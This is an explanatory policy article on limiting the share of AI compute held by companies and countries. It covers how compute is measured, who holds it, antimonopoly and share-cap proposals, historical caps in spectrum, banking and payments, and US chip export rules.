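# Limits on AI compute share for states and for private companies

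## Who holds AI compute, and what a share cap is

A compute share cap is a rule that limits the share of available AI computing power that any one holder may control. A cap on a company comes from the law of a country with authority over it, while a cap on a whole country comes from a treaty or from the export rules of the countries that supply its chips. Proposals of both kinds start from the worry that a few firms, or a single government, could end up with most of the hardware that advanced AI needs.

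"Compute", short for computing power, here means a holder's stock of specialised AI chips, weighted by each chip's speed. Developers need these chips to train a model, which takes weeks or months, and to run the finished model for users (inference). Frontier compute is the part of the stock in very large clusters, where companies train and run the most capable models.

Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, uses H100-equivalents, named after a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

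H100-equivalents measure compute only roughly, so a legal limit written in them would be imprecise too. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market with low arithmetic speed and high memory bandwidth. The chip scores poorly in H100-equivalents, but the ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* judges it arguably better than the H100 at inference. A buyer could therefore stay under a cap while building a large capacity to run models.

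### Why compute counts as power

AI developers work with three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) single out compute because the general performance of large models improves predictably as developers use more of it. More compute also lets a developer carry out more training runs at once. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized runs simultaneously.

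As AI systems do more of the work of AI research, chips translate more directly into influence. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, describes two ways this happens. First, a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments in parallel and put more AI researchers to work on them. The gain is less than proportional because research does not divide neatly into parallel tasks. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast. Second, a country with more compute can deploy more AI workers in its economy or armed forces, and this gain is closer to proportional. If two countries have equally good models, the one with nine times the compute can run roughly nine times as many AI workers.

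A larger national stock of AI compute also gives the US government more say over how others develop and use AI, according to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026). *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) extends the point to any country that hosts the data centres, arguing that hosts will help decide who controls the technology and on what terms.

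A share of compute is not the same as a share of capability. Dan Wang, writing in November 2026 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, says the United States has roughly seven times China's compute, but that its laboratories lead by only six to nine months. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given level of capability with fewer chips, and Sastry and colleagues warn that some narrow models could be dangerous while needing very little compute. A large share most reliably lets its holder run more experiments and more copies of a model.

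### Why chips are easier to limit than software or talent

A trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it at almost no cost. Algorithms spread through publications and conversation, and researchers change employers. Chips are physical objects, and one holder's use of a chip shuts out another's. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that follow from this or add to it:

- **Detectability.** Large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a big data centre with a heavy power supply. The first phase of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 147 megawatts of power.
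- **Excludability.** A seller or a government can keep a buyer from getting the hardware, which is much harder to do with an idea or a file.
- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips, and their rated speeds are known. This holds best when the owner cooperates; a rival's chips are far harder to count.
- **Concentrated supply.** A handful of firms dominate several steps of production, among them chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

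The last property gives chip-supplying states most of their leverage, because a shortage at one step limits output at every later step. The current example is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI considers it the main constraint on Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, and expects the company to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory.

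### The three parts of a share cap

Every share cap has to specify a holder, a total and a fraction. The share is the holding divided by the total, and a short calculation shows what a limit on it does and does not restrain:

5 million ÷ 20 million = 25%; later, 8 million ÷ 40 million = 20%

The first pair of numbers is close to Google's position at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, and the second is invented. In the second, the company has added 3 million H100-equivalents, a rise of 60%, but its share has fallen because everyone else's stock grew faster. Similarly, Chinese companies' combined stock has grown while their share of the world total has shrunk. A share cap limits how much compute a holder has relative to everyone else. It does not slow the growth of AI as a whole, which would require an absolute limit. A holder can also breach a share cap without buying any chips, if the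 total shrinks or regulators redefine the total.

The effect of a share cap can depend as much on the total it is measured against as on the percentage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use of compute in December 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is around 9% of a world stock of some 20 million, but 28% of the roughly 6.1 million used by the five leading American developers combined. OpenAI would therefore be well below a 20% cap on share of the world stock, but above a 20% cap on share of the five developers' use.

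"Holder" is also open to interpretation. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A cap on ownership would barely affect either of them, whereas a cap on use would limit them but might not limit the cloud companies. Google DeepMind, by contrast, used an estimated 1.6 million H100-equivalents, while its parent company owned about 5 million and divided the rest between cloud customers and its own products.

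Some proposals set a ratio between two countries' compute instead of a fraction. Either form can be converted to the other once the total is fixed. If the United States must keep ten times China's compute, China may hold at most one eleventh, or about 9%, of their combined compute.

### Who holds compute now, by country

The United States holds most AI compute on every available measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Epoch AI, 2025) put about 75% of the computing performance of known AI supercomputers in the United States in March 2025 and about 15% in China. At the start of 2019, the figures were about 70% and 20%. China's share seemed to reach about 40% in early 2022 before falling back, though the apparent rise may be due to limited data for those years.

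Phillips-Robins and colleagues report a similar distribution for May 2025, with almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States and less than 5% in the European Union. All the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large sites in operation.

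Forecasts point to further concentration. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) measures data centres by electrical capacity and puts the United States at 67% of the 13.8 gigawatts devoted to AI in 2024. Announced plans would raise the US share to 73% of 48.5 gigawatts by 2030, when China would have 2.5 gigawatts. The projection relies on what operators disclose, so it probably understates capacity in countries where they disclose little. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, predicted that the United States would have 80% of global computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). Bessent was describing a contest with China, and his figure is best read as a statement of ambition.

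The usual estimate is that the United States holds roughly 10 times as much AI compute as the next-largest holder. Phillips-Robins and Tan gave this 10 to 1 ratio in April 2026, with a likely range of 9 to 1 to 12 to 1. Parrack used 9 to 1 in October, and Wang's figure in November was about 7 to 1. The ratio depends heavily on what one counts, so these figures don't necessarily mean that the American lead is shrinking.

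Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American firms owned more than 70%. Those five firms alone therefore owned nearly 14 times as much as the Chinese companies. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents, perhaps a third of China's true total. Including them would lower the ratio to around 8 to 1.

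Measuring by access gives an even lower ratio. Chinese companies rent capacity in data centres abroad, many in Southeast Asia, which ChinaTalk estimates at about a million H100-equivalents. Including rented and smuggled chips, it estimates that China can use about 2.8 million, or an eighth of the world's stock, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If American users could draw on everything else, their advantage would be about 6 to 1. A rule that fixed a ratio without specifying location, ownership or access could be read in ways that differ by a factor of two.

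### Who holds compute now, by owner

A few companies own most of the world's AI compute, and their share has been growing. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the American "hyperscalers" that run the largest data-centre fleets, owned 71% of it in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in chips of its own design. Specialist cloud companies come next. The largest, CoreWeave, had about 850,000 H100-equivalents. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 and, unusually for an AI developer, owned most of the compute it used.

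The companies that build the most advanced models are a different group from the companies that own the most chips, although Google and Meta belong to both. Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading American developers add up to a little under a third of the world's stock of AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest goes to other cloud customers, recommendation and advertising systems, and many smaller users. Epoch AI expects the leading developers' share to grow much larger within a few years.

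AI compute looks more concentrated when grouped by country than by company. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, shows the same gap among developers of frontier models, counting models rather than chips. It uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure in competition policy that sums the squares of the percentage shares in a market, so a monopoly scores 10,000. When models were grouped by developer, the index was around 490 in 2025, which is very low. When they were grouped by the developer's nationality, it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026. For compute, a law that forced Google to sell half its chips to Microsoft and Amazon would change the ranking of companies without changing the American share.

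Governments directly own only a small share of AI compute. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, private owners account for about 85% of AI supercomputers in 2025. Public machines include Isambard-AI in Britain and LUMI in Finland, both listed in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). Figures for "sovereign AI", Nvidia's term for projects that governments outside the United States promote in their national interest, can overstate government ownership. These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies own most of them. Epoch AI's figure for China likewise covers purchases by Chinese companies and does not show how much the Chinese state owns.

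### State-backed compute

Legal ownership is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a government can use. "State-backed compute" here means any compute that a government owns, finances, directs or can legally commandeer.

The simplest way for a state to hold AI compute is to own it. The US national laboratories, for example, run large clusters of publicly owned AI chips for scientific work.

Under the second route, finance, the government pays and a company holds the chips. China set up an $8 billion national AI investment fund in 2025 and followed it in 2026 with a $295 billion spending plan for AI infrastructure, according to *Tokenpolitik*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Tokenpolitik* describes private firms as still central to Chinese AI, with the state supplying capital and subsidised compute.

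Direction means that a government influences where capacity goes and who may use it, regardless of who owns the chips. China launched its National Unified Computing Power Network in 2022 to pool capacity across the country, as an electrical grid pools generation. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the network as the country's most ambitious attempt to centralise compute, with 60% of planned capacity in designated hub areas. In the summer of 2026, a parallel scheme, the national supercomputing internet, gained a node called Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 domestic AI chips in Zhengzhou. *GT Economic Investigates* (Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that the cluster could meet 5 to 10% of China's domestic demand for AI output if it were used for nothing else.

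A government can commandeer private compute with only a statute and an emergency. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president order companies to fill defence contracts ahead of their other business. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property once it has ordered a mobilisation. Such powers could in principle extend to every data centre in a country, including those the government has never paid for or visited. Whether a cap can bind a government that holds these powers is a separate legal question.

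### Vertical separation, and the positions on capping

Vertical separation, a remedy for concentration that is easily confused with a cap, bars a firm in one layer of the industry (chips, cloud or models) from owning a firm in another. The US Congress applied the idea to railways in 1906, when it forbade them to carry most goods they had produced themselves. Google is the clearest modern candidate, since it designs chips, rents out computing power and trains the Gemini models. Separation would break it into three companies. DeepMind would have to rent its computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do, and would no longer be favoured by a parent that also serves its competitors. However, the new cloud company could keep all 5 million of Google's H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's stock, and continue to buy more. Vertical separation does not limit how much compute anyone holds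 within a layer or change how much is within one government's reach.

Proposals that address the quantity of compute fall into four types. Under a company cap, a single country would limit the share that any firm under its law may control. Under a supply cap, a country that makes chips, or controls the technology behind them, decides alone how much compute another country may obtain from it. Under a country cap, governments would agree to limit the total compute of all holders within their borders. Pooling would place frontier compute under an international body that several governments control jointly. Opponents of capping reject all four and would set no limit on anyone's share.

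## Capping companies within one country

A single legislature can pass a company cap, and its own courts can enforce it. A US law could cover most of the world's AI compute, because private American companies own it. A Chinese law would cover only the 5% or so that Chinese companies own. A European law could limit what American companies do in Europe, but it would have little power over their data centres in Texas or Indiana.

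### The case for domestic law

Legislatures have powers over companies that no treaty body has over states. They can compel disclosure, impose fines and order a company to sell part of itself. American lawmakers proposed all three in 2026, though not all for AI:

- **Disclosure.** A California bill would make large AI developers publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute, subject to independent verification, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.
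- **Fines.** A bipartisan bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to throttle or shut down a model that cost $100 million or more to train. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports fines of up to $20 million a day.
- **Forced sales.** Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to restrict what healthcare conglomerates may own. Its automatic penalties include forced asset sales, according to MLex's *US Senators Warren, Hawley introduce bill to 'Break Up Big Medicine'* (2026).

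The power to force a sale matters most, because the largest companies could afford the fines. At $20 million a day, a year of fines comes to $7.3 billion. According to *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali 2026), the five hyperscalers expected to invest about $700 billion in 2026, an average of $140 billion each. A company might well pay about 5% of that in fines to keep its chips. Congress has broken up a dominant company by statute before. The Glass-Steagall provisions of the Banking Act of 1933 separated commercial from investment banking and split J. P. Morgan & Co. in two.

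In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) make the fullest argument for acting early. They argue that a few companies control the chips and cloud services that every AI application depends on. Those companies can overcharge, favour their own products over those of competing customers, and turn their wealth into political influence. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules set in advance to antitrust suits brought after the harm. They also warn that waiting gives AI companies time to entrench themselves in the economy and politics, making weak or no regulation more likely.

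The same reasoning supports a share cap, which would apply before a company had grown too powerful to regulate. Existing US antitrust law allows a company to hold a monopoly it won through a better product or good luck, and punishes only improper ways of gaining or keeping one. A limit on size itself would therefore need a new statute.

### What antimonopoly writers propose

The main antimonopoly proposals for AI would restrict which businesses a company may combine and regulate how it treats its customers, but none would limit how much compute it may hold.

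Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the models and applications that run on it, a form of vertical separation they call structural separation. One advantage is that regulators only need to check whether a company owns a forbidden business. The main alternative is a neutrality rule, under which a cloud company may keep its AI business but must offer competitors the same access and prices. To enforce that rule, a regulator has to audit the company's conduct or rely on complaints from customers who may be afraid to make them. Narechania and Sitaraman also discuss interoperability rules, industrial policy, public alternatives to private services, and cooperative governance.

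*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a blueprint from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, turns the first two ideas into a full model bill. Cloud companies would have twelve months to give up any business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or online software, though they could still use AI internally to run their clouds. They would also have to offer similar customers equal access, prices and quality. The bill bans volume discounts, free credits and charges for moving data to a competitor, and forbids providers to favour their own affiliates when capacity is short. Federal agencies and state attorneys general could sue violators, and injured customers could recover three times their losses.

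Some of these rules would change who gets to use compute. Without volume discounts, for instance, the largest customers would lose a price advantage over smaller ones. But the rules would not limit how many chips a cloud company could buy or a developer could rent. The model bill covers cloud providers regardless of size, and it leaves out companies that run data centres purely for their own use. Ramzanali gives Meta's AI data centres as an example. A share cap with the same exclusion would have a serious gap, because some of the largest holders of compute are also large users.

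Ramzanali's 2026 paper proposes a "Glass-Steagall for AI" that would bar any company that develops AI models, or software that uses AI, from owning data centres or designing chips. Alphabet would have to sell Google Cloud and its chip and data-centre divisions, Microsoft would have to spin out its cloud business Azure, and SpaceX would have to undo its merger with xAI. OpenAI would have to leave its data-centre joint ventures and sell its stakes in the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Ramzanali is chiefly worried about a financial crash, because chip and cloud companies that invest in their own customers have an incentive to overbuild. Separation might therefore slow construction across the industry, but it would not limit how much compute any one company could hold.

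The "bright-line rules" proposed in the AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* would govern conduct rather than set a numerical limit. They would stop the largest cloud companies from favouring their own products or discriminating among customers. The toolkit also calls for vertical separation and closer scrutiny of mergers and partnerships.

The EU's Digital Markets Act similarly uses size to decide which companies must follow its rules of conduct, but places no ceiling on how large they may become. Data Governance Signal reports that on 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as "gatekeepers" under the act, the first such designations in cloud computing.

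### The nearest thing to a draft

No legislature appears to have enacted, or even fully drafted, a law limiting a company's share of total compute. The closest is California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a bill that State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026 with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. It would limit the share of a developer's own compute used for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. The office could also delay the internal use of models that automate AI research, or require a minimum share of compute for reducing risk. Before taking any such step, it would have to make formal findings and consider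 less burdensome options.

The bill would not stop a laboratory from growing or from increasing its share of the world's compute. If the limit were 20%, a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could use 200,000 of them for self-improvement, and if it doubled its total, it could use 400,000. But the bill would create a regular, independently checked account of how much compute each developer uses, which a share cap needs.

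Other percentages in recent proposals are easy to mistake for company caps. A US export rule of January 2025 set limits of 50, 25 and 7% on where cloud companies could place their own chips. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed giving the US Treasury a 50% stake in AI companies. The American Action Forum, which opposes the plan, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to the Treasury. That would change who owns the company without reducing the number of chips it has.

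### Who counts as one holder

The drafters of a company cap would first have to decide which companies to count together. A parent and its wholly owned subsidiaries plainly count as one, but partial stakes are harder to classify. The Vanderbilt model bill treats one company as controlling another if it has 25% or more of the other's stock, profits or assets on dissolution, or can appoint a quarter of its directors. The bill also includes a broader test for influence exercised in other ways.

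The 25% test would give odd results if applied to a compute cap. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, so the two would have counted as one holder. A funding round that reduced the stake to 24% could have made them separate holders in law without any chips changing hands. Alphabet's stake in Anthropic, which Ramzanali put at 14% in 2025, would have fallen below the threshold even though Alphabet also supplied Anthropic with cloud computing.

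A lower threshold creates the opposite problem. Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all invested heavily in Anthropic. If any significant investment met the threshold, Anthropic's compute would count in full against all three. Regulators could instead divide it in proportion to each company's stake, but a minority investor may have far more or far less influence than its stake suggests.

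Leases and cloud contracts matter even more, since a cap on ownership would miss developers that rent their compute, and a cap on use could miss the cloud companies. The safest rule is to count rented chips towards both the owner's holding and the renter's, but only once in the total. For example, Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle would count towards both Amazon's holding and Anthropic's. The companies' shares would then add up to more than 100%, but this does no harm because the cap applies to each company separately.

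Such a rule would need a minimum term, or anyone who rented a chip for an hour would count as a holder. It might cover contracts that last more than a year or give one customer exclusive use of a site. Companies would respond by signing eleven-month contracts with options to renew, so regulators would have to count the options too.

### Which total to use

A competition authority would find revenue easiest to measure, but revenue is a poor guide to compute. Ramzanali puts Amazon's share of cloud revenue at 29%, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. Yet Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, partly because it uses so many chips for its own products. Google would therefore exceed a 20% cap on AI compute but fall well below a 20% cap on cloud revenue, which Amazon would exceed.

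The drafters would also have to choose whether to measure a company's share against the national or the world total. A legislature can order every owner in its territory to report, so it could know the national total fairly well. It would have to rely on estimates for much of the rest of the world, and a company close to the limit would have good reason to dispute those estimates in court.

### Growth, acquisitions and the excess

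A cap can apply to all growth or only to acquisitions. A cap on acquisitions is easier to enforce, because merging companies already have to notify regulators, but it would have had little effect on AI so far. The five hyperscalers increased their combined share by buying and designing chips, without taking over any major competitor.

A cap on all growth makes planning harder for companies. They order chips many months ahead, and their share of compute when the chips arrive depends on how many their competitors have received by then. A company could order cautiously and still exceed the limit because a competitor's shipment was late. Averaging each company's share over several months would reduce that risk. Regulators could also approve large orders in advance, treating each one like an acquisition.

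The law must then say what happens to the excess. Take a company with 5 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million, roughly Google's position, and a cap of 20%. There are three ways to bring it into line:

- **Sell to others.** The total stays at 20 million, so the company must sell 1 million.
- **Retire chips.** This shrinks the total as well, so the company must retire 1.25 million. It would then have 3.75 million out of 18.75 million.
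- **Stop growing.** The company keeps all 5 million and waits until everyone else's stock has risen from 15 million to 20 million. If that stock doubles every year, the wait is about five months.

In a fast-growing market, a freeze is by far the least disruptive remedy, because no compute has to be destroyed or sold. It is also the remedy most open to the objection that a cap would make a country lose its technological lead, since the leading company would have to stop adding compute while foreign competitors kept buying.

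A forced sale works faster, but the buyers with the most money are likely to be other hyperscalers, some of them close to the limit themselves. A company could instead spin off part of its compute and give its shareholders shares in the new business. Ramzanali argued in a 2025 blueprint that investors may even gain from such a split. But the same people could end up controlling both companies. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of its votes. If an Alphabet spin-off had the same share structure, a test based on voting control would count the two companies as one holder, and the split would not reduce that holder's share of compute.

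### The US spectrum cap

Share caps on companies exist in other industries. In 1994 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the American airwaves, ruled that no company could hold more than 45 megahertz of mobile-telephone spectrum in any one area. About 180 megahertz counted towards the total, so the cap was about a quarter of the spectrum and left room for at least four competitors.

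The FCC defined a licence holder well. It generally attributed a licence to anyone with a 20% stake, and also to a company that ran the network under a management contract and had real influence over its services or prices. A carrier therefore could not escape the cap by leaving the licence in someone else's name. The FCC also made concessions, letting some small businesses hold larger stakes before the licence counted against them and, in 1999, raising the limit to 55 megahertz in rural areas.

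The FCC's spectrum cap was comparatively simple to enforce because no one could use the spectrum without a licence or transfer a licence without the FCC's approval. The commission knew who held each licence and could refuse a deal before it closed. Companies need no equivalent licence for chips. They buy them from private sellers, and Google designs its own. A compute cap would probably need a similar check, such as requiring chip designers and manufacturers to confirm a buyer's share of compute before a large delivery.

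Mobile companies wanted more spectrum for new data services, and the FCC concluded that competition was now strong enough without a fixed limit. It raised the cap to 55 megahertz everywhere in 2001 and abolished it on 1 January 2003. It then reviewed deals individually, looking more closely when a company would hold more than about a third of the suitable spectrum in an area. The six national carriers of 2003 had become three by 2020. The cap's removal was not the only cause, since building networks is expensive and regulators approved each merger, but a quarter-share limit would have been an obstacle to the largest deals. The FCC had created the cap by regulation, so it could abolish it without a vote in Congress. A compute cap written into a statute would be harder to remove, and also harder to correct if the fraction proved wrong.

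### The US deposit cap

The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 limits concentration in banking by barring federal regulators from approving an interstate acquisition if the buyer would end up with more than 10% of all deposits in insured American institutions. A bank may still pass 10% by attracting customers, and regulators may waive the limit when the bank for sale is failing.

Large banks have used both exceptions. Bank of America stayed just under the limit when it bought FleetBoston in 2004, and later grew past it. By 2023 JPMorgan Chase was also above 10%. The law stopped these banks from buying healthy competitors but gave regulators no power to make them shrink. When First Republic Bank failed in May 2023, JPMorgan Chase, already the country's largest bank, bought it and took on about $92 billion of deposits, a purchase the cap would normally have forbidden.

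The original limit also left out savings institutions, which hold deposits as banks do, until Congress extended it to them in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A compute cap that covered cloud companies but left out private data centres would have the same kind of gap.

An AI law would be hard to write without an exception like the one for failing banks. If a large AI developer or a specialist cloud company collapsed, the hyperscalers would be among the few buyers able to take over its data centres quickly. Ramzanali considers such failures likely in a crash and proposes that the government turn stranded data centres into a public cloud. That would give regulators an alternative to selling to the hyperscalers, but the government would then control the chips, and the cap might not apply to it.

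### India's cap on payment apps

India has tried to cap companies that were already over the limit. Its Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets people send money between bank accounts through apps such as PhonePe and Google Pay. In November 2020 the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the system, announced that no app could handle more than 30% of transactions by volume, averaged over the previous three months. PhonePe and Google Pay each had about 40% at the time.

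The rule took effect in January 2021, but existing apps had until the end of 2022 to comply. NPCI later extended that deadline to the end of 2024, and on 31 December 2024 extended it again to 31 December 2026. The extensions gave the two leading apps six years from the announcement to comply. Their combined share grew from about 80% to about 85% by late 2024.

Under the planned remedy, an app over the limit would have to stop signing up new users. Even this seemingly mild step was hard to impose, because hundreds of millions of people relied on the two apps and no competitor was ready to take over so much of their business. Each delay gave the two apps more time to grow, which made the next deadline harder to enforce.

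NPCI did enforce a different limit over the same years. When it admitted WhatsApp's payment service in November 2020, it capped the service at 20 million users, then raised the cap in stages and removed it at the end of 2024. WhatsApp needed permission to expand, whereas PhonePe and Google Pay would have had to give up market share they already held. For four years, NPCI restricted a newcomer that might have taken customers from the two leaders, while the limit on the leaders themselves was on hold.

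A legislature that capped compute would also have to choose what fraction to allow. Based on figures for the end of 2025, a cap of 30% of the world's AI compute would have left every owner some room to grow, while a cap of 20% would have put Google over the limit immediately and given it a strong reason to ask for an extension.

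## Capping other countries by controlling the supply of chips

A country that supplies AI chips can limit another country's compute by refusing to sell it more. The United States is in the best position to do this, and its export rules are the closest thing to country caps that any government has put into law. The rules cover chips designed by Nvidia and other American companies, as well as chips made abroad with American technology. A processor made in Taiwan for a customer in Malaysia can therefore need a US licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and issues the licences.

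### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the bureau issued its most ambitious supply cap. The *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, and sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Top tier.** Eighteen allies, among them Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and much of western Europe, could buy chips with essentially no limit on quantity.
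- **Middle tier.** Most of the world received a fixed allocation per country. India was in this tier, as were Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and 19 members of NATO, including Poland and Portugal.
- **Bottom tier.** China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal, as they could before the rule.

A buyer's nationality mattered as well as its location. A Chinese company would be refused chips for a data centre in Brazil just as it would for one in Shanghai.

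The bureau measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800. Each middle-tier country could receive 790 million TPP over the three years from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

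A security agreement with the US government could double that allocation. The bureau would normally approve licences up to the limit and refuse them beyond it. Chips that arrived before 2025 and orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year did not count towards the limit.

The country limits were fixed amounts, so they were not strictly share caps. Fifty thousand H100s were about 0.25% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and that share would have shrunk as the stock grew. The bureau planned to review the allocations every year but gave no figures beyond 2027.

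### Limits on companies in the same rule

Companies could avoid the country allocations by applying for their own approval. A company based in a middle-tier country could become an approved national company, with a separate limit for each country where it operated. That limit started at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rose in steps to about 320,000 in 2027. In return, the company had to meet strict standards for physical and computer security, remove advanced Chinese AI chips from its supply chain, and send the bureau a list of its customers twice a year.

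Cloud companies based in top-tier countries could apply for a broader approval that covered most of the world. They could place no more than 25% of their compute outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least 50% of their compute in the United States.

These percentages applied to the combined chips of a company, its parent and its subsidiaries. They did not limit the company's share of the world's compute, and a company that doubled its stock at home could double its stock abroad. A company with 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Google owned at the end of 2025, could have placed 1.25 million outside the top tier, including up to 350,000 in any one country.

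| Owner of the chips | Limit, in H100s or share of own compute | Counts towards the country's allocation? |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer without special approval | 50,000 for the whole country, or up to 100,000 with an agreement | Yes |
| Approved national company | 40,000 per country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | No |
| Approved company from a top-tier country | 25% outside the top tier, 7% in any one middle-tier country | No |

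One rule therefore limited both countries and companies, and the owner's status determined which limit applied to a chip. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirmed that chips sent to approved companies would not count against the host country. The rule therefore capped only the compute in a middle-tier country that belonged to companies without American approval, not the country's total. If all five American hyperscalers had been approved and each had placed 7% of its chips in Malaysia, the country could have hosted about a million H100-equivalents, or 20 times its basic allocation. Three approved national companies could have added another 960,000.

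*With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) explains why the diffusion rule took this form. Since 2023 the bureau had required licences to export chips to countries such as the UAE, because officials feared that Chinese companies were renting chips there or buying them through shell companies. Negotiating each deal separately took months, so the rule offered standard terms, with American cloud companies and a few trusted local ones acting as gatekeepers. It also barred approved companies from training the most advanced closed models in middle-tier countries without permission.

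### How the rule ended

The diffusion rule's main requirements never took effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told enforcement staff not to apply it. According to *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

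The rule formally remained in place after the announcement. The bureau did not publish the formal regulation it had promised until 18 months later, on 19 November 2026, as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which rescinds the diffusion rule and states that it "has never been enforced". In the meantime, companies could not be sure which of its provisions still applied, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

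The bureau kept American jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, whatever their destination. A future administration that wanted to bring back country allocations would have to write new limits, but it would already have the jurisdiction to apply them.

### A limit based on American sales

The Trump administration introduced its own quantity limit in January 2026, this time for China. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed but has more and faster memory. Phillips-Robins and Tan calculate that it has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than China's best chip, Huawei's 910C.

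A seller's total shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its shipments of that chip to US customers. The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay US orders or use factory capacity that US customers need. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

The bureau still refuses by default to license chips shipped directly to China from countries other than the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that President Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips the day before the rule took effect. Kessler argued in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) that the sales would strengthen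 the American technology industry.

### Why a 50% limit can raise China's share

The 50% limit applies to sales of one product, not to the total compute a country has built up from all sources. If China has a tenth as much compute as the United States but buys half as many new chips, its compute will rise as a fraction of the US total.

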